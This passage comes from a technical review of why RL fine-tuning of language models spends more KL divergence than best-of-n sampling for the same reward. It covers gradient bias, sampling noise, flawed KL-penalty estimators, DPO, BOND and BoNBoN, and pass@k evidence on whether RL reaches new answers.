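as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show for pass-or-fail rewards. (With N prompts, the rate is divided by N.) The ratio stays fixed if the two responses start out equally likely, and otherwise grows until every response is right.

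| Average reward | KL of tilting | KL of gradient ascent | Split after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 82:18 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 92:8 |
| 0.99 | 2.22 | 2.48 | 97:3 |

If training goes on forever, the probability of the more likely response approaches 1 and the KL approaches log(1/0.07) ≈ 2.66 nats, compared with 2.30 for the tilted policy. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, but with a single prompt and exact gradients, this changes the speed of training and not its path.

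### Why the natural gradient avoids the bias

A different kind of gradient removes this extra cost. The ordinary gradient treats a change of 0.1 in any logit as equally large, even though such a change matters much more for a common response than for a rare one. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to each change in the weights. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F cancels the factor of probability, and each step becomes

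new π(y) ∝ old π(y) · exp(η · A(y)),

where η is the step size and A(y) the advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this is the multiplicative weights update, a classical rule from online learning. Two responses with the same reward have the same advantage, so a step multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. After k steps, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(kη · r(y)), which is the tilted policy with λ = 1/(kη). In the three-response example, about 44 steps of size 0.1 raise the average reward to 0.9 at a cost of 1.76 nats.

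Language models have too many weights to compute the full matrix F. Developers usually train them with Adam, an optimizer that divides the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Adam follows neither the ordinary gradient nor the natural one, so the bias in the example may be larger or smaller in practice.

### Where a language model would have this bias

Training on the same three responses uses less KL divergence if the model makes its choices in a different order. Suppose the first token determines whether the response is right, with a 0.1 probability that it is, and the second determines which of the two right responses it is, with a 70:30 split. Each choice has its own logits. After a right first token, both options for the second lead to a reward of 1, so both have zero advantage and the exact gradient doesn't change their split. Gradient ascent therefore reaches an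 average reward of 0.9 with the minimum KL divergence for that reward, 1.76 nats.

The bias therefore acts where good options compete with each other and with bad ones at the same step. If a choice between synonyms never affects the reward and its logits are separate from all others, its expected gradient is zero. This limits how much of the gap the bias can explain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that first picks a strategy and then an answer, and finds that training without KL regularization collapses the model to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If the most likely strategy started with 10% of the total probability of valid strategies, collapsing to it would add log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. To account for tens of nats, training would also have to settle on particular wording within each strategy.

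Real models use the same weights for every prompt rather than separate logits for each choice, so an update for one prompt also changes the probabilities for others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a small transformer that solves 64 multiplication problems and has only 100 possible answers, which let them compute every probability. They rewarded the correct answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer equally. Tilting would leave the wrong answer's share of the two answers' combined probability unchanged, at 12.8% on average.

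Training with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, lowered that share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. Training penalized that answer on all the other problems, and the shared weights carried the penalty over. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, but the ten runs varied too much to show a clear rise. The direction of the change also depended on Adam's learning rate. At high rates, the share rose even when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer.

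The effect is small here because each prompt has only two accepted answers. Dropping one that held 12.8% of the accepted probability adds 0.14 nats of KL divergence. A language model has far more equally good responses to each prompt, and shared weights could shift their proportions in the same way, including the proportions of different wordings that receive the same reward for that prompt.

### Steady movement and random walks

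Noise should make KL grow differently from a bias. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

so KL is roughly half a squared distance, with F setting the scale in each direction. If training moves the weights by the same amount v at every step, the total change after k steps is kv, and KL is ½k² · vᵀFv. KL then grows with the square of the number of steps. If the steps are instead independent random errors with covariance C, they partly cancel. The expected KL is ½k · tr(FC), which grows only in proportion to k.

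Suppose steady movement and a random walk both reach a KL divergence of 0.1 nats after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the steady movement will have reached 10 nats and the random walk 1 nat.

In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps without a KL penalty. They relied on this pattern to estimate the effect of retraining the reward model several times during RL. They assumed that √KL adds up from one round to the next, as distances do along a straight line, whereas KL itself would add up along a random walk.

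Quadratic growth in KL is evidence against noise as the only cause of RL's extra KL, but it is not evidence that the movement was useful. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the natural gradient's KL after k steps of size η is ½(σηk)², so KL grows quadratically even on the path that uses the least KL for its reward. If training also moves steadily in a direction that earns no reward, three times as fast as the useful movement (both measured by their effect on √KL), total KL still grows quadratically but is 1 + 3² = 10 times the minimum at every step. Reward still grows in proportion to √KL, but with a smaller coefficient, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues saw for proxy reward once training was well under way.

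KL from a random walk grows in proportion to the number of training steps, k, while the useful KL grows with k², so the random walk's share of the total shrinks as training goes on. If this noise caused the gap, the ratio of RL's KL to the minimum should be highest early in a run and then fall toward 1.

The argument has several weak points:

- **The approximation is local.** It holds for small changes in the policy, but the RL runs went to tens of nats. F changes along the way.
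- **Steps are not constant.** Learning-rate schedules, shrinking gradients and Adam's momentum all affect the growth of KL. Momentum also makes successive errors point the same way, so a random walk can look steady over short stretches.
- **Noise can start a steady drift.** If two right responses are equally likely, exact gradient ascent leaves them so. Sampling will favour one of them by chance, and the bias then widens the difference. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes this sequence and adds a final stage, in which a response with a probability far below 1/K rarely turns up among K samples and so has almost no chance to recover.

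So noise could determine which useless changes occur, and the bias could then make them grow. KL would then increase faster than in a pure random walk, even though the changes would never have begun without noise.

### Does it matter that each step starts from the last?

Gao and colleagues suggest that, intuitively, RL uses more KL than best-of-n because each RL step modifies the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n searches very close to the initial policy, so its KL grows only about as fast as log n.

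Starting each step from the latest policy explains why RL can move so far from the initial policy, since repeated steps have no KL ceiling like best-of-n's log n, but it doesn't explain why RL gains less reward per nat. Natural-gradient steps also start from the latest policy, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each one maximizes reward minus a KL penalty measured from that policy. For a fixed reward on whole responses, these steps still produce the tilted policy, which gets the highest reward possible for its KL from the initial policy.

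Each training step starts from the last policy, so useless changes carry over and add to the KL divergence. Without a penalty on KL from the initial policy, a change that earned no reward at step 10 remains at step 1,000 unless a later error happens to reverse it. PPO's limit on each update doesn't undo such changes either.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent work has tracked the path of training more closely, though mostly by measuring weights rather than KL. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed individual weights and the log-probabilities of fixed texts through RL training on checkable tasks. They covered 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, including GRPO. In every setting, a straight line fitted against the training step explained most of the movement, with a typical R² above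 0.7.

That figure alone is weak evidence for steady movement, since a straight line fits even a pure random walk with an average R² of about 0.4. Extrapolation is a harder test. Wang and colleagues extended a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 without further training. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving until the line reached about step 900. In a random walk, the first 300 steps would not predict the direction of the next 600.

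For small changes, KL is half the variance of the log-ratio, so if log-probabilities change in proportion to the number of steps, KL grows quadratically at first. These results, from much newer models, therefore agree with the growth that Gao and colleagues reported. They also make it harder to separate noise from bias. Wang and colleagues argue that noisy rewards cause the steadiness, because noise obscures rare patterns and training then reinforces only the frequent ones. When they added artificial noise to supervised training, the median R² for the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58.

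Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that adds random changes to all the weights and then moves towards the changes that scored well. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no KL penalty. Under evolution strategies, the squared distance of the weights from their starting point grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. Under GRPO, unlike in a random walk, it levelled off after about 50 of 79 steps, but this may be because the learning rate fell towards zero during the run.

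On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far, yet its KL on the task was 0.21 nats, compared with 0.38 for GRPO. Random movement in weight space can therefore add almost no KL, because most directions hardly affect the task. GRPO's noise probably increases KL more for the same distance moved, because it is made up of gradients of the sampled responses' log-probabilities, which point in the directions to which the policy is most sensitive.

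Chance can also greatly affect how much KL a run uses. Hoy and colleagues repeated their GRPO training with three random seeds. KL on Countdown was between 0.29 and 0.45 nats. On chemistry questions, which came third in a sequence of tasks, the same settings gave between 0.07 and 3.74 nats. Accuracy on chemistry also varied widely, so training may have gone wrong in the run with the highest KL.

### What makes noise expensive

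A policy-gradient update usually gives every token in a response the same advantage. Consider a response made of 201 choices, each between two equally likely tokens and with its own logit. One choice decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, and the other 200 don't matter. When a response succeeds, training makes all 201 chosen tokens more likely. For the 200 irrelevant choices, these changes average out to zero, but they don't cancel completely in any finite sample.

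Under the local approximation, if T is the number of irrelevant token choices and N is the total number of responses sampled so far, the KL from the irrelevant choices is T/N times the KL from the useful one. With 200 irrelevant choices and eight responses per step, this ratio is 5 after 5 steps, 1 after 25, and 1/40 after 1,000. Noise from these choices therefore can't sustain a tenfold KL gap over a long run. A tenfold gap after 1,000 steps would require 72,000 irrelevant choices.

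Two features of real training raise this ratio. A model that shares weights across thousands of prompts has many more irrelevant directions than one response has tokens. Rewards also vary for reasons that training can't turn into repeatable behavior. If the useful choice accounts for only 1% of the variance in reward, the wasted KL is 100 times as large, and after 1,000 steps it is still 2.5 times the useful KL.

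One such case is when successes are rare. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a success only about 8% of the time. When it does, GRPO gives every token of the successful response an advantage of about 2.6, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes the general point that the signal then comes from very few samples, often only one.

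*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports measurements that fit this account. For each prompt, it compares the average gradient over eight responses with the spread around that average. GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio was −12.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and −16.8 on the much harder BeyondAIME. The ratio itself can't be negative, so these values must be on a logarithmic scale, which means noise exceeded signal on both. The models were looped, an unusual design that passes the internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The gradients were taken with respect to the models' outputs, not their weights.

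Low reward variance among responses to the same prompt also slows training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Even an accurate reward model can produce low variance, because it can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give them almost identical scores.

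However, slower training doesn't necessarily mean more KL. The proof assumes exact gradients, and Razin and colleagues warn against confusing the variance of rewards with the variance of gradient estimates. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor shrinks signal and noise together, so the T/N ratio above stays the same. Low reward variance makes noise add more KL only when some of the noise doesn't shrink with the variance. PPO has such noise because it estimates the average reward with a learned model, and an error in that estimate adds the same amount of noise however close together the rewards are.

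Stale samples add another kind of error. To save time, developers often have one copy of the model write responses while another trains. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), the writing copy is three steps behind, and training treats its responses as if the current policy had written them. PPO and GRPO can also make several updates on one batch. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that clipping, which limits each update, keeps this stable but biases the gradient. Errors from old samples and clipping can push the policy in the same direction for many steps. The KL from these errors would then grow quadratically with the number of steps, and using more samples per step would not remove it.

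## Does the gap close when the training is changed?

If RL's extra KL comes from the bias and noise of gradient training, better training should reduce it. A trained policy that matched best-of-n's reward at the same KL would prove that changing a model's weights doesn't have to require more KL than selecting among samples. Researchers have varied the KL penalty, replaced the RL algorithm, and trained models to imitate best-of-n. Models trained to imitate best-of-n come closest, but exact best-of-n still does better.

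### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but it didn't change how much gold reward a policy had at a given KL. They compare this to early stopping, since a penalized run ends up about where an unpenalized run would be if stopped at the same KL. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate).

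A perfect optimizer would show the same pattern, because natural-gradient steps without a penalty pass through the optima for progressively weaker penalties. The penalty would then only determine where training ends. But at low KL, RL's gold reward is far below best-of-n's, and adding the penalty did not raise it.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, so the unpenalized runs had used more KL than they needed to reach the same proxy reward. But the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same, so the penalty only increased how far the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward.

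A later experiment avoids most of this problem by rewarding final answers that match a known reference answer. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 math problems from the MATH dataset. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same training reward at a lower KL. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues saw for the proxy reward, and it shows that a penalty can do more than stop training early. The experiment had no best-of-n curve, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remained.

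### A penalty that doesn't pull

Some training code contains a KL penalty that has no restraining effect at all. Tang and Munos trace the error to how the code computes the gradient of the KL:

1. The weights affect the KL in two ways: they set the log-ratio of each response, and they set how often the policy writes it.
2. The gradient therefore has two parts, E[∇ log π(y)] and E[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) · ∇ log π(y)].
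3. The part without the log-ratio is always zero, because the probabilities sum to one and any increase for some responses is a decrease for others. All of the pull towards the initial policy comes from the other part.
4. A programmer estimates the KL from sampled responses, adds the estimate to the training loss, and lets software differentiate it. The software treats the samples as fixed, so it ignores how the weights affect which responses the policy writes.
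5. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, k1, the software returns only the part that averages zero. The penalty then adds noise to training and doesn't hold the policy back.

The two-response example from Section 1 shows the size of the error. The initial policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives A a probability of 0.9. If a single logit controls the choice, the gradient of log π with respect to it is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The correct gradient of the KL is 0.9 × 0.588 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.609 × 0.9 = 0.198, so a working penalty pushes the logit down. The next table gives the average gradient from differentiating each of the three estimators in Section 4.

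| Estimator in the loss | Average gradient | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | None, apart from noise |
| k2 | 0.198 | Correct |
| k3 | 0.400 | Penalizes the KL with the two policies swapped |

An unbiased estimator of the KL can thus give a useless gradient, as k1 does when differentiated in this way, and a biased one such as k2 can give the right gradient.

The k3 penalty does pull the policy back, but towards a different optimum. Tang and Munos give this optimum as λπ₀(y)/(c − r(y)), where λ is the penalty's strength and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It has no within-reward KL, but it isn't an exponential tilt, so it uses more KL than necessary for its reward.

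On MATH, the k3 penalty and a correct one gave similar curves of reward against KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy has moved only a little. The choice of penalty mattered more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the two started far apart. A correct penalty on each token reduced the KL between them, while the k3 penalty reduced it only slightly.

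Even the correct gradient for each token is incomplete, because early tokens affect the KL of later ones. In Section 4's two-token example, the second choice has a KL of 0.368 nats after an A and zero after a B. A penalty that treats each token separately leaves out the extra KL that results from writing A first. In the imitation experiment, the complete gradient reduced KL faster than the token-by-token version.

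### Does the error affect older results?

Tang and Munos warn that these problems may affect two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and they find the same design in GRPO's published pseudocode. Older work usually included the penalty in the reward instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard approach as subtracting λ times the log-ratio from the reward and then running PPO, and lists the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues among the papers that did this. With this approach, the log-ratio multiplies ∇ log π like any other reward, which gives the correct part of the gradient.

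The error can't have affected the main runs of Gao and colleagues, which had no penalty. In their runs with a penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier, and a penalty with an average gradient of zero wouldn't cause that. The GRPO runs that fell short of the theoretical limit in 2026 could have had a k3 penalty in the loss, as in the published pseudocode. But PPO fell at least as far short in the same experiments, so this error is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortfall.

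A correct penalty doesn't guarantee efficient training either. Tang and Munos also tested a small problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the optimal policy exactly. With a correct penalty and four samples per step, training stopped improving before it reached the optimum. It got closer with 16 or 64 samples per step. They kept the learning rate fixed, but lowering it would presumably have helped too.

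This result limits the argument in Section 6 that noise matters less as a run goes on. That argument assumes that the policy keeps moving in a useful direction. Once a penalty balances the reward, the useful movement stops, but noise keeps moving the policy around the optimum.

### Other algorithms with the same optimum

DPO starts from Section 3's expression for the reward, λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant, where π is the tilted policy. In the standard statistical model of preferences, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO therefore replaces the reward with λ log(π/π₀) and adjusts the policy's weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. It has the same optimum as KL-penalized RL if the preferences fit the statistical model.

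Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large on film reviews, then trained it further to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. They varied PPO's target KL from 3 to 12 nats and DPO's penalty from 0.05 to 5, and measured reward and sequence-level KL every 100 steps.

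DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's shortfall on this task. The objective can't explain it either, because both methods have the same optimum. The remaining explanation is the training itself, including how well the researchers tuned it, though they did normalize PPO's rewards and tune its settings for this comparison.

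DPO's lead over PPO may not be general. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on film reviews with a smaller GPT-2 model. DPO's reviews outscored the initial model's more often than PPO's did, but their average reward was lower. Rafailov and colleagues' comparison also had no best-of-n curve. Google's Controlled Decoding experiments included one, and best-of-n beat both DPO and PPO at equal KL.

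Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, changed the way RL itself handles KL. They argue that PPO's treatment of the KL penalty is ad hoc. Their algorithm, KLQ, instead learns the value of each possible next token, defined as the reward that the policy can expect after writing it, minus the penalty for later KL. It writes this value as

Q(s, a) = λ log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] + V(s),

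where s is the text so far, a is the next token and V(s) is a learned value for the text so far. Training reduces the squared error between Q and an estimate based on sampled responses. Any change in Q also changes the policy, so no separate policy update is necessary.

KLQ didn't improve the trade-off between reward and KL. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, it reached about the same reward as PPO at each KL, both on Reddit summaries and on a helpful and harmless assistant task, and the differences looked mostly like noise. There is reason to expect similar results, because Brown and colleagues prove that ideal KLQ updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task.

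The experiment is weak evidence that PPO's inefficiency doesn't come from its ad hoc treatment of KL, because each run took only about five hours on four GPUs and both algorithms used default settings that other people had tuned for PPO.

### Making best-of-n the target of RL

RL can also train a model to produce best-of-n's output in a single attempt. Section 3's factor for a response with percentile rank x, n·xⁿ⁻¹, equals n·exp((n − 1) log x). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes best-of-n the optimum of KL-penalized RL with log x as the reward and λ = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-64, for example, corresponds to a λ of about 0.016. The reward is −4.6 for a response at the 1st percentile, −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th percentile, so avoiding bad responses raises the reward much more than distinguishing between good ones.

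Amini and colleagues tested this target directly with variational best-of-n (vBoN), which uses PPO to minimize the KL from the trained policy to the best-of-n distribution. They drew about 200 responses per prompt from the initial model in advance to estimate each score's percentile. A larger n doesn't require more samples, because n only sets the strength of the penalty.

For the film reviews, they trained policies with different penalty strengths and identified the frontier, the policies that no other trained policy beat on both reward and KL. The next table gives each method's share of this frontier. Win rate is how often a trained model's review outscores the initial model's. BoNBoN also imitates best-of-n, but without RL.

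| Method | Share of frontier by win rate | Share of frontier by average reward |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

The result for average reward is the most informative about PPO. With perfect training, ordinary PPO would have come out slightly ahead of vBoN, because its optimum is the tilted policy and vBoN's is best-of-n. Ordinary PPO's smaller share therefore suggests that its training fell short. Amini and colleagues note that RL algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards. Percentiles have the same scale on every prompt, which may make them easier to train on. But the ordinary PPO runs used a library's default settings, so tuning might also have helped.

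Exact best-of-n still did better than every trained policy, including vBoN. The true difference may be slightly larger, because the plot uses the upper-bound formula for best-of-n's KL. The shares in the table count policies, so they don't measure how far each method fell short of best-of-n.

The evidence from summaries is more mixed. Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with vBoN at n = 100 and with ordinary PPO at a comparable penalty, then scored the summaries with a larger reward model. vBoN did significantly better at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but about the same as PPO at higher ones. KL is usually measured at temperature 1, where vBoN had no clear advantage. The experiment also did not compare the two methods at equal KL.

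### Repeated best-of-2

J-BOND, an algorithm from Sessa and colleagues, does not require choosing n in advance. It trains the policy to imitate the best of two samples from a second model, the anchor, which gradually moves toward the policy. Taking the best of two best-of-2 samples is the same as taking the best of four original samples, so six perfect rounds would produce best-of-64, with its KL of 3.17 nats. Each round after the early ones would add about 0.69 nats. Here too, each step can start from the latest policy without wasting KL.

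J-BOND draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. The policy's response gets a reward of −log 16 (about −2.8) if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A response of median quality scores lower than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is about −0.69, which is log 0.5.

The training objective combines both directions of KL. A form of RL can minimize the KL from the policy to the target, while minimizing the KL from the target to the policy leads to supervised training on the better of the two anchor responses. Sessa and colleagues included the supervised term because the RL term alone can make a policy collapse onto too few responses. Weighting the two terms equally produced a better trade-off between reward and KL than using either alone. This fits the idea that collapse wastes KL, although they did not measure within-reward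 KL.

J-BOND was tested on Gemma 7B, Google's 7-billion-parameter model, as a conversational assistant. The baseline was REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, with four KL penalties between 0.001 and 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL than every baseline run, and its KL grew in proportion to the number of training steps. The best J-BOND model solved 54.2% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE model. The experiment had no exact best-of-n curve, so it shows that J-BOND improved on REINFORCE but not how much of the gap to best-of-n remained.

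### Averaging weights

If noise adds KL without adding reward, averaging a model's weights over many steps should help, because random errors partly cancel. This can raise the reward at a given KL if the useful changes remain. When reward grows as √KL, moving the weights back towards the initial model only moves the policy back down the same curve of reward against KL. In the local approximation, halving the total change in the weights halves the gain in reward and quarters the KL.

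Sessa and colleagues tested one form of averaging in J-BOND. At every step, they set the anchor's weights to 98% of its old weights plus 2% of the policy's current weights. In a comparison run, they instead copied the policy into the anchor every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL was significantly lower with the averaged anchor.

They say averaging makes training more stable by reducing variance, in line with earlier results from WARP, a method that averages the weights of trained policies. The lower KL is therefore consistent with noise as a cause. The comparison doesn't isolate noise, though, because the averaged model was the training target, not the policy whose KL they measured. A smoothly moving target could also lower the KL by avoiding the sudden change every 50 steps.

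### Imitation without RL

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained a model to imitate best-of-n from a fixed set of samples. They drew eight responses to each prompt from the initial model and kept the best and the worst. Their training loss has two terms:

- **Likelihood.** One term makes the best response more likely.
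- **Contrast.** The other compares the best response's log-ratio with the worst one's and pushes the difference towards (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). This is the average difference under exact best-of-n, about 18.1 for n = 8.

A model trained on the contrast term alone can satisfy it by making both the best and worst responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in practice much of it went to very long ones. The likelihood term prevents this by keeping the best response likely.

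Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, both at several penalty strengths, but not with PPO. They started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it to write single replies as a helpful and harmless assistant and to summarize Reddit posts. A separate reward model served as the ground truth. BoNBoN had a better win rate for its KL than either baseline. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but they changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its responses.

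One BoNBoN model beat the initial model about 85% of the time on the assistant task, compared with 89% in theory for exact best-of-8. A model's weights can therefore represent a policy that gets most of best-of-8's win rate from a single sample. Best-of-n would need a KL of about 0.9 nats to reach an 85% win rate. The researchers plotted BoNBoN's KL but did not list its value, so it is unknown how far it exceeds 0.9 nats.

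They also found that the estimated KL poorly reflected the large differences in length. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating KL from a limited sample, but a large change in length can also have a small true KL. If the initial model writes long responses 10% of the time, a policy that writes only those responses, in their original proportions, has a KL of just 2.3 nats from the initial model.

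### RL compared with supervised training

RL looks inefficient compared with best-of-n, but not compared with supervised training on outside answers. As described in Section 5, GRPO in *RL's Razor* reached a given accuracy with much less KL than this supervised training, even without a KL penalty. RL learns from responses the policy already writes, whereas outside answers may be ones it would almost never write.

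The source of the responses also mattered in the BoNBoN experiments. Gui and colleagues found that both DPO and IPO worked substantially better with the initial model's own best and worst responses than with the pairs in the original datasets, which other models had written.

Supervised training can be inefficient even when it uses the model's own responses. Two groups trained a model simply to reproduce best-of-n's outputs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would match best-of-n exactly. In practice, Amini and colleagues found a poor trade-off between reward and KL, and Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the initial model.

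One likely reason is that best-of-n's outputs contain little information about why they were selected. Best-of-8 differs from the initial policy by only 1.2 nats. By comparison, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −100 under the initial model if its tokens average −1 each. Most of what a model could learn from one sample is therefore its particular wording, which has nothing to do with the reward. The worst response helps because training can compare it with the best one, much as policy-gradient training compares each response with the average.

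## Does RL reach answers that best-of-n cannot?

RL might use its extra KL divergence to reach answers that best-of-n can't. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among n samples from the initial policy. RL samples from a policy that training has already changed, so it can find responses that the initial policy would almost never produce.

RL runs routinely pass 30 nats of KL divergence, which is impractical for best-of-n. When n is large, best-of-n's KL is almost one nat below log n, so reaching 30 nats would take about e³¹, or 3 × 10¹³, samples for every prompt. Generating them at a million responses a second would take eleven months.

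A policy can reach a KL of 30 nats by collapsing onto a single ordinary answer, so a large KL doesn't show that the policy has found anything new. Whether best-of-n can match an answer depends on q, the probability that a single sample from the initial policy is at least as good.

### Impossible, unaffordable and merely unlikely

The next table gives the number of samples that best-of-n needs for a 95% chance of drawing such an answer, and the minimum KL divergence of a policy that always gives one.

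| q | Samples needed | Least KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 27.6 |
| 0 | No number is enough | Infinite |

The last row rarely applies. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so every finite response also has a nonzero probability. One exception is top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step and can make some responses impossible.

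In practice, compute limits which answers best-of-n can reach. Best-of-300 will usually find an answer with a q of 1%. When q is one in a trillion, best-of-n would need too many samples to be practical, and a trained policy that gave such answers reliably would need 27.6 nats of KL divergence.

RL wouldn't find such a rare answer at the start of training either, but it could get there in stages. Suppose that learning to give somewhat better answers makes the next-better kind 100 times as likely. Six such stages would make the rare answer a trillion times as likely, and each takes only a few hundred samples. Best-of-n can't work in stages because it always samples from the initial policy.

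### The same reward for more KL

This explains why RL covers a wider range of KL, but not why it uses more KL to reach a gold reward that best-of-n also reaches. If best-of-64 gets some gold reward with 3.2 nats and RL needs 32, the extra 29 nats were not needed to reach that reward, since 64 samples were enough.

Those 29 nats could still be worthwhile if they eventually lead to a better policy. Ideal natural-gradient training wouldn't need them, but a real network might have to change a lot before the reward improves.

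RL's higher gold peak in the 2022 experiment is some evidence that the extra KL lets it reach answers that best-of-n cannot. But best-of-n's gold reward fell because the proxy picked the wrong answers, since drawing more samples never removes good ones. RL may therefore have found answers that were missing from the samples, or the proxy's errors may have misled it less. One could test this by selecting from the best-of-n samples by gold reward instead of proxy reward. If the selected answers score higher than RL's peak, RL didn't need to go beyond the sampled answers to reach that peak.

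### What the initial model solves in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether RL lets a model reach new answers. They compared models on math, code and visual problems before and after RL with checkable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. They mostly drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. This is the score that best-of-k would get with a perfect checker.

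The RL models did better with one response per problem, but the initial models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter initial model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter initial model solved 23, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved.

The initial model's lead over the trained model grew as training continued. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO and tested on 821 new problems from the same competition-math dataset.

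| Training steps | Solved with 1 response | Solved with 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the initial model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. Sampling the RL model at a higher temperature, to match the initial model's variety, narrowed the gap between their scores at large k but did not close it. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the rarer solutions.

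These results are evidence against the idea that RL's extra KL came from reaching new answers, at least in standard training. To match the final RL model's 28.3%, best-of-n with a perfect checker would need between 3 and 256 samples, which puts its KL at no more than 4.55 nats. Comparing the two methods at equal reward also requires the RL model's KL, which pass@k doesn't measure.

### Longer training

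ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known case for the view that RL can reach answers best-of-n cannot. It took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained it with GRPO for much longer than usual. It used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy, so the penalty didn't tie the final model to the original one. ProRL reported that training expanded what the model could solve, especially on puzzles where the starting model did badly.

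Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, retested ProRL with far more samples per problem, using 4,096 or 8,192 for math and up to 16,384 for puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. RL models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though by a smaller margin.

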